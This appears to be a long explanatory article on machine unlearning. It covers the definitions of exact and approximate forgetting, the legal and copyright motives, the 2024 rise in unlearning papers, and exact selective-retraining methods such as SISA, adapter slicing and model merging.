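# Machine unlearning: the main families of methods, the 2024 surge in papers, and why reliable forgetting has not followed

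## What machine unlearning is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a model after training. The target may be the effect of particular training examples, such as one person's medical record, or a fact, topic or ability that the model learned from examples nobody has listed. The obvious method is to train a new model without the unwanted material. This is slow and expensive for a large model, so researchers look for ways to change the existing model that achieve the same or nearly the same result with much less time and money.

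Two requests to remove information from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, can sound alike but need different things. For example, a woman might ask the model's owner to remove her home address, which appeared on a single web page in the training data. Someone else might ask the owner to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which appears in thousands of training documents. Nobody needs that particular fact removed, but it is similar to many that people do want removed.

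### Why deleting the record does not change the model

A database keeps the woman's address in a row, and deleting that row removes the address from later query results. A trained model has no rows, only weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them.

Training sets the weights by repeated correction. The model processes a training document and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that comes next (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly it did. For a document made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the loss is

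L = −log Pr(x₁) − log Pr(x₂ | x₁) − … − log Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives the woman's correct house number a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of documents. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model, usually with far less data. Most unlearning methods for language models are forms of fine-tuning.

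Erasing the web page with the address from the company's disks does not change the model, and the page left no separate trace there that anyone could cut out. Its gradient shifted a huge number of weights slightly, and every later training step started from the shifted weights. Even an engineer who had recorded the original step could not undo its effect by subtracting it, because the later steps would have been different without it. The first warning to policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is that there is no way to cleanly locate and delete one training example among a model's weights.

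The model can still output the address. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples to which the model gave suspiciously high probability. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a real person's name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the person had posted as the contact for a software project. Those details appeared in only a few training documents, and some other copied sequences appeared in just one. GPT-2 had memorised these sequences even though its average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, a small gap that had led many people to assume large models did not memorise.

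Extraction does not need much skill either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open language model whose training data included the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. The experimenters prompted it 5,000 times with only an empty email header. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron files.

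### The retrained reference

To judge whether a procedure has removed the effect of the woman's page, the field has settled on comparing the resulting model with one trained without the page. Let D be the full training data. The forget set F contains the training examples whose effect the owner wants to remove, here the one page, and the retain set is the rest of D. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) explains that such a model is perfectly private with respect to the forget set because it has never been exposed to it. We can be sure of this without understanding how the weights store information.

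One complication is that training involves chance. Software picks random starting weights and shuffles the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. There is then no single retrained model to match, only a probability distribution over the models that retraining might produce. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, wrote the definition accordingly. Let X be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and Y the retrained reference, both random. The procedure achieves exact unlearning if

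Pr[X ∈ S] = Pr[Y ∈ S] for every set S of possible models.

S can be any collection of models, such as all those that complete "She lives at" with the woman's true address. Exact unlearning makes an unlearned model just as likely to be in S as a model that was never trained on her page.

Approximate unlearning settles for coming close, and in its loosest sense the term covers methods with no proved bound whatever. Where there is a bound, it usually takes a form borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from data without exposing any individual in the data. For two small numbers ε and δ, and again for every set S,

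Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

The ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The δ is an extra allowance, which matters most for events that should almost never happen. Suppose the retrained reference produces the woman's address by chance once in 10,000 training runs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit for an unlearned model is just under 3 runs in 10,000. With ε = 5 and the same δ, the limit is about 1.5 in 100. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the reference rate. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The mathematics doesn't determine which values are good enough for the woman, or who should choose them.

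The second inequality rules out overshooting, where a model's conspicuous silence about one person is a sign that her data were once in the training set. Suppose a procedure produces models that always refuse to discuss where the woman lives, while 99 in 100 retrained references would make some wrong guess. If S is the set of models that guess, the second inequality becomes 0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is at least 0.99.

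Differential privacy itself is stricter. It requires that training on any two datasets that differ in one record produce nearly the same distribution of models, so the guarantee covers every record in advance. If a developer trains this way, a single deletion request requires no action, because the model already meets the bound. The guarantee weakens as more records are removed. In the simplest version of the theory, removing k records multiplies ε by k. This kind of training also tends to reduce accuracy, which is one reason developers have not simply adopted it.

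### Who wants a model to forget

The first motive was legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. Research participants also withdraw consent in practice. Ginart and colleagues open their paper with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's records.

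Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is unsettled. The article covers personal data and does not mention models. Papers on unlearning commonly assume that it applies to them, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still very much under debate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, partly addressed the question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. National regulators decide case by case. A model that outputs the woman's address is hard to call anonymous, so extraction experiments bear directly on the legal question.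 The GDPR more clearly covers the collection of the page than the weights. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), out for public consultation since July 2026, state that the GDPR applies to scraping that involves personal data.

Copyright is a second source of pressure. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. It also records a €15 million privacy fine that Italy's regulator imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which was later set aside after a court challenge. Developers also have their own reasons to want unlearning. They may discover that some training data had wrong labels, was out of date, or was planted by an attacker to corrupt the model. They may also want a model to lose knowledge that would help someone build a biological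 or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In that case no individual is demanding erasure, and there may be no list of documents to remove.

Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts these motives into access revocation, where someone takes back data that the developer had no right to keep, and model correction, where the developer wants to repair the product. Access revocation may require proof that the data are gone. For model correction, Liu thinks good test results can be enough, much as companies deploy models they judge sufficiently safe. These categories help in deciding how strong a guarantee to demand, but the motives also differ in what has to be removed, and that difference does not match Liu's two categories.

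### Removing influence and removing knowledge

The woman's request concerns a particular document, so its natural aim is to remove that document's influence, which is exactly what the retrained reference captures. The Paris request is aimed at knowledge removal, meaning the model should lose a fact, whichever training examples taught it.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines both aims by a reference model that the unlearned model should match. For the first aim, the reference is trained on everything except the forget set F. For the second, F is only a sample of some concept or behaviour, and the reference is trained on data with every example of that concept removed, which may be far more than F. If F already contains every relevant example, the two references are the same. Otherwise they can be very different. Researchers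 disagree over which aim should be called "unlearning".

The difference between removing a page's influence and removing the knowledge in it depends on the page's memorisation score. A training example's score is the probability that a model gets the example right when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. Suppose 90% of models trained with the woman's page complete her address correctly, and practically none trained without it do. Her page scores about 0.9, and removing its influence changes the model's outputs a lot. A page stating that Paris is the capital of France scores about zero, since models get that right with or without it. The correct way to remove that page's influence is to leave the model unchanged, while removing the knowledge would take a drastic change.

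A model can therefore meet the first aim and still answer questions about the forget set correctly. If the retrained reference answers such a question correctly because it generalises from other data, the unlearned model should too. A method that makes the model fail on every item in the forget set may have moved it away from the reference.

Most motives for unlearning can lead to either problem. A developer who has found every mislabelled example faces the first; one who has found a tenth of the poisoned examples and wants to remove the poison's effects faces the second. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms built for a complete list of corrupted data failed catastrophically when given a partial one. In copyright, a publisher who objects to the use of one article wants its influence removed, whereas the owner of a cartoon character mostly cares about pictures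 of the character. Removing hazardous knowledge is almost wholly the second problem, and the target is similarly vague. Chemistry that helps with a weapon is also part of ordinary chemistry, so someone has to decide how much to remove. The boundary is unclear even in the Paris example. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has lost the fact should also lose the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. For broad abilities, there may be no set of examples to leave out, in which case the second reference is undefined.

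Suppression, which stops a model from expressing something its weights still encode, satisfies neither aim. A company could fine-tune the model to decline questions about the woman, for example. A filter that blocks certain outputs has a similar effect without changing the weights. That may be enough for a company in some situations. But the model still encodes the address, so anyone who gets around the refusal may be able to retrieve it, and Bogen and colleagues warn that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires the data to be removed.

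### Where retraining falls short

Retraining a model from scratch without a document guarantees that the document has no influence on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how far this prevents a model from outputting the removed text. They trained language models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, and found 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-weight model. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

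The passages survived because the data still contained near-copies, with a few characters or the punctuation changed, which the team found for every surviving passage it looked up. When the filter also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the survival rate fell to about 1%. The remaining passages tended to be sequences such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment on OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-weight model, that removed 1,000 memorised sequences. A significant fraction of them remained extractable.

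These experiments show how hard it is to draw up the forget set. They do not show models producing private facts from nothing, and Liu and colleagues found no case of that. If the woman's address also appears on a directory site with the street name abbreviated, retraining without the original page may leave it in place. If every copy is removed, her address is probably safe, because a model could only guess it. In the Paris example, deleting one document achieves nothing, and deleting a thousand probably achieves little. The same problem arises with images. Bogen and colleagues show an image resembling Mickey Mouse that was generated by CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. The training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

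Retraining a model without the woman's page can also harm other people's privacy. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's details from the training data can lead a model to memorise other people's.

### Why anyone looks for a shortcut

Retraining achieves the first aim for every learning algorithm. Ginart and colleagues conclude that the only challenge in deletion is computation. In their analysis, any ordinary learning algorithm must process each of its n training examples at least once. Spread over m deletion requests that arrive one at a time, this comes to a minimum of roughly n/m units of work per request. Retraining after each request takes about n units, which is m times as much.

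Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens, and a single training run takes weeks or months on very expensive hardware. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a public competition in unlearning methods, identifies model size and the frequency of requests as the two factors that make retraining prohibitive. Liu suggests that developers could collect requests and honour them all at the next scheduled retraining, if regulators accepted the wait. Someone whose address is circulating may consider a year's wait an undue delay.

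An unlearning method that avoids full retraining has to remove what retraining would remove and also keep the model's utility, meaning how well it does on everything outside the unlearning request. Checking the removal properly requires a retrained model for comparison. For the largest models, the owner was trying to avoid paying for that retraining, so in most cases nobody has one.

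## How the field grew, and the surge of 2024

The phrase "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang published *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their method suited models built from sums over the training data. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each word occurs in spam. To make it forget an email, its owner subtracts that email's words from the counts, which gives exactly the filter that retraining without it would give. The problem is older than the phrase. Bogen and colleagues point to work from over two decades ago by Cauwenberghs and Poggio on "decremental learning", a way of removing examples from a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between two kinds of example).

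### From privacy law to language models

Most of the early interest came from privacy law. The "right to be forgotten" has been familiar in Europe since 2014, though Liu notes that policymakers at the time were not thinking of trained models. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers began asking what erasure would mean for a model. Ginart and colleagues' 2019 paper dealt with clustering, which sorts data points into groups. In 2020 Guo and colleagues proved bounds on approximate unlearning for linear models, and in 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, so that a deletion would require retraining on only one part. Others adapted these ideas to recommender systems and to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

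Unlearning research turned to language models later. In October 2022 Jang and colleagues reversed the ordinary training procedure, so that the model got worse at predicting the text it was supposed to forget. A year later Eldan and Russinovich, in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make one of Meta's Llama models forget the Harry Potter books. Much of the earlier research was little help with language models, so there was a lot of room for new methods. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, explain that even partial retraining costs too much for a model with billions of weights, and that a scheme that divides up the data in advance cannot help if the developer trained the model without it.

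The aim of unlearning also changed. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers, and unlearning may change which one it gives. A language model can produce almost any text, and its owner usually cares about what it produces. Bogen and colleagues describe how researchers therefore widened "unlearning" to include suppressing outputs as well as removing the influence of data. Some of the growth in unlearning papers comes from this wider use of the word. By 2026, Yoon and colleagues were arguing in the subtitle of their position paper that the term "is overused in LLMs".

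### Counting the papers

*Machine Unlearning Papers and Benchmarks*, a public reading list on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows how the field has grown. A copy from December 2025 has 114 entries for 2023 and 215 for 2024. Another public list, limited to language models, had 352 papers at about the same date. Its yearly count grew much more proportionally, from about 17 papers in 2023 to about 117 in 2024.

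| Year | General list | Language models only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6 | – |
| 2020 | 10 | – |
| 2021 | 37 | – |
| 2022 | 82 | about 5 |
| 2023 | 114 | about 17 |
| 2024 | 215 | about 117 |
| 2025 | 219 (new preprints only to July) | about 212 |

Growth was also steep before 2024. The general list more than tripled between 2020 and 2021 and more than doubled the year after, though from a small base. 2024 stands out for the number of papers added, about a hundred more than in 2023. On the language-model list, the increase came in bursts, with about 2 papers in January, 20 in June and 24 in October. The June and October peaks came shortly after submission deadlines for major conferences, which may explain them.

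Bogen and colleagues counted papers on arXiv, the site where most researchers in the field post their work, often before a journal or conference has accepted it. By 4 December 2024 they had found 810 papers on machine unlearning, 428 from that year and 382 from all earlier years combined. Their 2024 figure is about twice the general list's, so the list is far from complete.

arXiv as a whole was growing too, but its submissions came nowhere near doubling in 2024. Even a rise of a third, which is more than arXiv managed, would have taken the general list only from 114 entries to about 152. Most of the increase therefore belongs to something narrower than academic publishing in general. It may not all belong to unlearning, though. Research on language models of every kind was expanding quickly, and a fairer comparison would set unlearning papers against those. Some of the rise must simply be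 unlearning's share of that expansion.

The lists contain errors. The 2024 part of the general list includes two papers twice, one on memorised text and one on second-order methods. Kurmanji and colleagues' study of unlearning in databases appears under both 2023 and 2024. A few entries have little to do with unlearning, such as a paper on aligning image generators with human preferences. Correcting these errors would lower the 2024 total by perhaps ten, too few to change the overall trend.

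The dates are also a problem, because the general list mostly files a paper under the year of the conference that accepted it. *Who's Harry Potter?* was public in October 2023 but counts towards 2024, and the benchmark MUSE, public in July 2024, counts towards 2025. The work was therefore often done a year earlier than the list suggests. Volunteers maintain these lists, and authors can ask them to add a missing paper. As a list becomes better known, more authors will do so, and the list will grow faster than the field.

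A keyword search of a database avoids this problem but can miss relevant papers. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Their arXiv query required a title to contain a form of "unlearn" and either "LLM" or "large language model". That query finds the benchmark TOFU, whose title ends in "Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs". It misses *The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning*, one of the most widely used papers in the field, and MUSE, whose title has "language models" without "large". Shankar and colleagues also searched other sources manually to catch papers that the databases had not fully indexed.

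The filter applied after the search affects the count just as much. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) searched for "unlearning" in work published after 2020, then kept only papers from leading venues and reviewed 103. That is a reasonable way to choose what to read, but the resulting count is a poor measure of how much the field produces. The number of papers in 2024 depends on the definition used, but the direction of change is the same in every count.

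### What the 2024 papers were about

In a rough sort by title, about 110 of the general list's 2024 entries concern language models, including models that handle both text and images. About 43 concern image generators, and about 62 cover everything else, from recommender systems to forecasting electricity demand. A similar sort of the 2023 entries gives about 17 on language models, 11 on image generators and 86 on everything else.

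On these figures, generative models account for the entire increase. The list included fewer papers from the rest of the field, which had done most of the work on exact unlearning and proved bounds. That fall is less certain than the rise, because it may partly reflect what interested the volunteers. Still, very little of the new work extended the older research with guarantees. The extra papers concerned generative models, and Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of those guarantees were designed for other kinds of models.

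The papers on image generators mostly deal with "concept erasure", which tries to stop a model from drawing something specific, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a living artist's style. Their titles often don't include the word "unlearning", so a keyword search would miss many of them, and the language-model list leaves most of them out by design. The goal is to remove knowledge, or sometimes only to suppress it, and seldom to remove particular training images.

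About 16 of the 215 entries introduce benchmarks or ways of evaluating unlearning, about 16 are attacks or critiques, and about 7 are surveys. Most of the remaining 175 or so propose a method, although some study memorisation or apply unlearning to another problem. Papers that propose methods usually include tests, but the inventors choose those tests themselves. Only perhaps one paper in thirteen was written mainly to check whether somebody else's method worked.

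### Why 2024

The reasons for the surge are harder to establish than the surge itself. Researchers state their motives in their introductions, and by May 2024, as Liu observed, privacy was no longer the only one. But researchers may choose a topic first and find a justification for it later.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, just before the surge, and Liu's post discusses the case. *Who's Harry Potter?* and other early unlearning papers on language models came out before the newspaper sued. Only two of the 215 titles for 2024 contain the word "copyright", against about nine with "privacy" and about fourteen with some form of the word "safe". Titles are a crude guide to motive, though, and plenty of papers discuss copyright without mentioning it in the title. The lawsuits probably made the topic feel urgent and helped researchers explain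 why it mattered, but there is little direct evidence that they started much of the research.

Competitions have a clearer effect, at least on a small scale. Five of the general list's 2025 entries come from SemEval, an annual set of language-processing contests that included an unlearning task that year. Teams normally write a paper about their entry. The better-known competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 probably added fewer papers directly, because entrants worked on a small image model and the growth was in language models, but it may have spread techniques. Liu notes that most unlearning methods for large models use the same sort of heuristics the entrants tried, such as adding noise to the weights or fine-tuning on the retain set.

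Ready-made benchmarks probably mattered more. TOFU appeared in January 2024, WMDP in March and MUSE in July. Before that, a group testing a new method had to assemble a forget set, choose measurements and run other people's methods for comparison. Afterwards it could download most of what it needed and report its scores alongside everyone else's. Shankar and colleagues describe current evaluation as centred on these three benchmarks and a fourth, RWKU. Researchers therefore did adopt them, but the papers may have been written anyway. The growth in the language-model list, from about 47 papers in the first half of 2024 to about 70 in the second, fits the idea that the benchmarks helped.

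The same benchmarks made it easier to publish without a proof. Older privacy research usually supported a claim of unlearning with a mathematical argument. WMDP tests a model's hazardous knowledge, and Liu gives it as an example of a test that can be enough for model correction. Interest in removing hazardous knowledge gave the field a new purpose and a new standard of success that a fine-tuning experiment could meet in days.

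Running experiments on a small budget required models that anyone could download. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Training all the weights takes several times as much memory, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, which reduces the number to train by several orders of magnitude, according to Lizzo and Heck. Eldan and Russinovich reported that their Harry Potter fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics processor, while Meta had spent more than 184,000 processor-hours on the original training. A university laboratory could pay for the fine-tuning but not the original training. The 117 papers on language models in 2024 could hardly have appeared if every experiment had required a company's resources.

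The low resource requirements also help explain why so many of the papers resemble each other. A typical method for language models has one term that pushes the model away from the forget set and another that preserves the model's utility, and researchers can replace either term, reweight it or apply it to fewer weights. For example, the general list includes *Negative Preference Optimization* in 2024, then *Simplicity Prevails: Rethinking Negative Preference Optimization for LLM Unlearning* and *Low-Rank Negative Preference Optimization* in 2025. Such variations can be worthwhile, but many variations on one idea share its weaknesses, and they make the number of papers a poor measure of how many different approaches researchers have tried.

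### After 2024

Output kept rising in 2025. The general list has 219 entries for that year, slightly more than for 2024, even though its newest preprints date from July. The language-model list has about 212, compared with 117 the year before. About 115 of the 2025 entries fall in the first half of the year and 97 in the second, so growth may have levelled off, or the volunteers may not have added all the latest papers yet.

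Neither list covers 2026, and it is unclear whether that year has produced more papers than 2025, but work has continued. In September, *TULIP* (2026) proposed another method for language models. It cites unlearning papers from that summer's ACL and ICML conferences. One of them, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, had been public since May 2025, so a list organised by conference would count it a year late. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) appeared in November.

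Doubts about the results have grown along with the literature. Papers from 2024 include *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, and those from 2025 include *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* and *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 180 papers, concludes that the field is still in its early stages and has fundamental problems with its definitions and evaluation. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, found no family of methods that produces a model equivalent to the retrained reference.

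## Selective retraining: training again only what the deleted data touched

A developer can match the retrained reference exactly without repeating the whole training run, but only by preparing for deletions before training starts. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in their 2021 paper *Machine Unlearning* (not the 2024 survey of the same title). SISA divides the training data into parts so that a deletion affects only one.

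### How SISA works

Suppose a company has a million web pages, one of which contains a woman's address. It splits the pages at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each shard. No information passes between the models during training, so her page can influence only one of them.

Within a shard, the company adds the data in slices. With 50 slices of 1,000 pages each, it trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. It then continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and keeps adding one slice at a time until the model has trained on all 50. To answer a query, the company runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried adding a model that learned which of the others were most reliable for a given input. This raised accuracy only modestly, and some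 deletions would have required retraining the extra model too, because it had its own training data.

When the woman asks for deletion, the company finds her page in, say, slice 30 of shard 7. The checkpoint from the end of slice 29 was saved before the model trained on her page. The company loads that checkpoint, deletes the page and repeats the training from slice 30 onwards. It doesn't retrain the other 19 models.

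This is exact unlearning because her page never influenced anything that the company kept. If the company had trained the whole system without her page, the other 19 models would have had the same training, and so would the model for shard 7 up to the end of slice 29. The company repeats all the training after that point without her page. Randomness affects the retrained system in the same way as one trained from scratch without her page, so the two have the same probability distribution. The argument works for any model that learns in steps, however its weights store information. But the comparison is with a 20-model SISA system trained on the retain set, and a single model trained on the same data in the ordinary way might be more accurate.

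### The cost of a deletion

With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining at most 5% of the system. Slices reduce this further, but by at most a third on average, however many there are. The later stages train on nearly the whole shard, so they account for most of the work, and the company has to repeat them wherever the page was. With R slices, the company repeats an average of 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training. For 50 slices that is 67%, which lowers the average retraining per request from 5% to 3.4% of the full training.

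Sharding saves less when the company handles several requests together. If K requests fall on random pages, each one misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/20, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/20)^K. The expected share of the system to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/20)^K

This comes to about 40% for 10 requests and 92% for 50, so deleting fifty pages out of a million is enough to affect almost every shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the computation needed for simultaneous requests among SISA's limitations.

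With SISA, handling the 50 requests one at a time would take about as much compute as two and a half full trainings, compared with 50 full trainings for an ordinary model. If the company can wait and handle all 50 at once, SISA takes 0.92 of a full training and an ordinary model takes one, so SISA is most useful to a company that has to act on each request promptly.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested batches of deletion requests on image and shopping data, using 20 shards, each split into 50 slices. They measured the speed-up by counting how many records the system had to process again, after checking that training time grows in proportion to that number.

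| Data | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase (shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The speed-ups roughly match the calculated values. For 8 requests, sharding alone should give a threefold speed-up, and slicing accounts for most of the rest.

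Accuracy drops on ImageNet (where the model gets five guesses per photograph) because each shard has too few photographs of each class. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so each of 20 shards gets about 64, whereas each Purchase shard gets over 6,000 records per class. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points on ImageNet. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over 5 points even on the simple tasks.

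Starting from a pretrained model helped much more. Bourtoule and colleagues used SISA with 10 shards to adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a smaller image dataset. The loss in accuracy fell to about 4 points, or less than 1 if the model was allowed five guesses. But the guarantee no longer covers the ImageNet photographs, because they influenced all 10 models.

In their experiments, sharding saved time only while a batch contained fewer than about three requests per shard. They argue that this is enough in practice, because people ask to delete roughly one record in a million. The argument is weaker for very large datasets. At that rate, a billion pages would bring 1,000 requests, and a company that handled them in one batch would need more than 330 shards to save any time.

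A company that can predict who will request deletion may reduce retraining by grouping those people's data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the system's predictions less fair. People whom a model treats badly may be more likely to request deletion, and grouping them would confine their data to a few of the models.

### Why sharding suits language models badly

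A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so the company would have to run all 20 models for every token. Storing 20 models with 7 billion weights each would take 280 gigabytes, at 14 gigabytes per model, and storing the 1,000 checkpoints would take 14 terabytes. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but adds more models to train and store. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, concludes that this trade-off limits how far exact unlearning can scale.

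The answers would probably be worse too. Language models improve with more text, and each of these would be trained on a twentieth of it. A fact that appears on only three pages would reach at most three of the 20 models, and the others could outvote them.

Duplicates increase the amount of retraining. Any second copy of the woman's address is probably in another shard, and the company has to retrain on that shard too. Documents that mention Paris as the capital of France would be in every shard, so removing that fact would mean retraining the whole system.

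Retraining can also disrupt a running service. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, point out that a company must either stop using a model while it retrains or use an older checkpoint that performs worse. If deletion requests affect the first slice of every shard, no usable checkpoint is left and the whole system has to train again from scratch.

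### Sharding only the fine-tuning data

Most later versions of SISA for language models divide only the fine-tuning data, so all the parts can share one model from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do this with adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains.

In a method called S³T, the developer trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1 of the data and freezes it. The adapter in the next layer down then trains on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone in slice 3 asks for deletion, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two never trained on slice 3, so the unlearning is exact, and it happens at once with no retraining. The model loses whatever the switched-off adapters had learned, including from people who had not asked for deletion.

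A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter. To guard against this, the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1, and uses whichever copy loses the fewest adapters. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that using more orders than slices brings no benefit. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights. The guarantee is exact but assumes all deletion requests concern the fine-tuning data.

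Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid running several models by combining them into one. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each contributor's data. If the pretrained weights are W₀ and contributor i's copy ends with weights Wᵢ, the change due to that contributor is

τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

The merged model is W₀ plus the average of these changes. To remove someone's contribution, the developer repeats that person's fine-tuning, which reproduces their τ, and takes it out of the average. The result is exactly the model that merging everyone else's changes would have produced.

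The repeat must produce exactly the same weights as the first run, so it needs the same data, random seeds, software and type of hardware. A company that had already erased the woman's file could not unlearn it this way unless it had stored her τ, which is as large as the model itself if adapters aren't used.

Plain merging loses accuracy as the number of contributors grows. The 2024 benchmark TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, one for each author, the merged model gave the right answers no higher probability than the pretrained model did. To fix this, they assign each weight a random sign, plus or minus, before any training, and a contributor's fine-tuning may move the weight only in that direction. A mask with one bit per weight records which weights each contributor moved, and the developer applies that mask to the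 merged model when serving that contributor. With the masks, the average probability of the right answer was 99%.

Earlier methods also used masks, but computed them by comparing each contributor's model with the merged one. Removing one contributor changed the merged model, so the developer had to fine-tune on everyone's data again to rebuild the masks. Kuo and colleagues' masks depend only on each contributor's own data and the random signs, so the developer can delete one mask and leave the rest unchanged.

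This method saves a lot of computation when many people leave. If 500 contributors leave one after another, it fine-tunes on one person's data per request, about 500 times in all. Retraining an ordinary model after each request means training on the data of everyone who remains, which adds up to going through one person's data about 125,000 times. The initial training takes 10,000 steps, compared with up to 800 for an ordinary model. In the largest test, with 2,500 Reddit users, the masked model was 82% accurate, compared with 74% for one model trained on everyone's data and 86% for 2,500 separate adapters, which took up about 30 times as much space.

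The masks help only if the system can identify which contributor it is serving, so they may suit an email program that adapts to its own users but would not suit a public chatbot that answers strangers. As with S³T, the guarantee is exact and covers only fine-tuning data.

### Exact methods for earlier training

The woman's page was probably in the pretraining data, which neither of these methods can reach. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to doing so. It starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner then adds an "expert", a block of weights trained on that owner's data while the public model stays fixed. A router decides which experts process each token. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its entry in the router, which removes all the influence of the owner's data.

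Shi and colleagues trained experts on seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, and built models with up to 37 billion weights. The collections are large bodies of general text, so the method goes well beyond ordinary fine-tuning. But it can remove only a whole collection. If a news publisher withdraws its archive, deletion is immediate, but if the woman wants one article removed from that archive, the publisher has to retrain its expert. The method cannot remove her page if it was in the public text, which came from a general crawl of the web.

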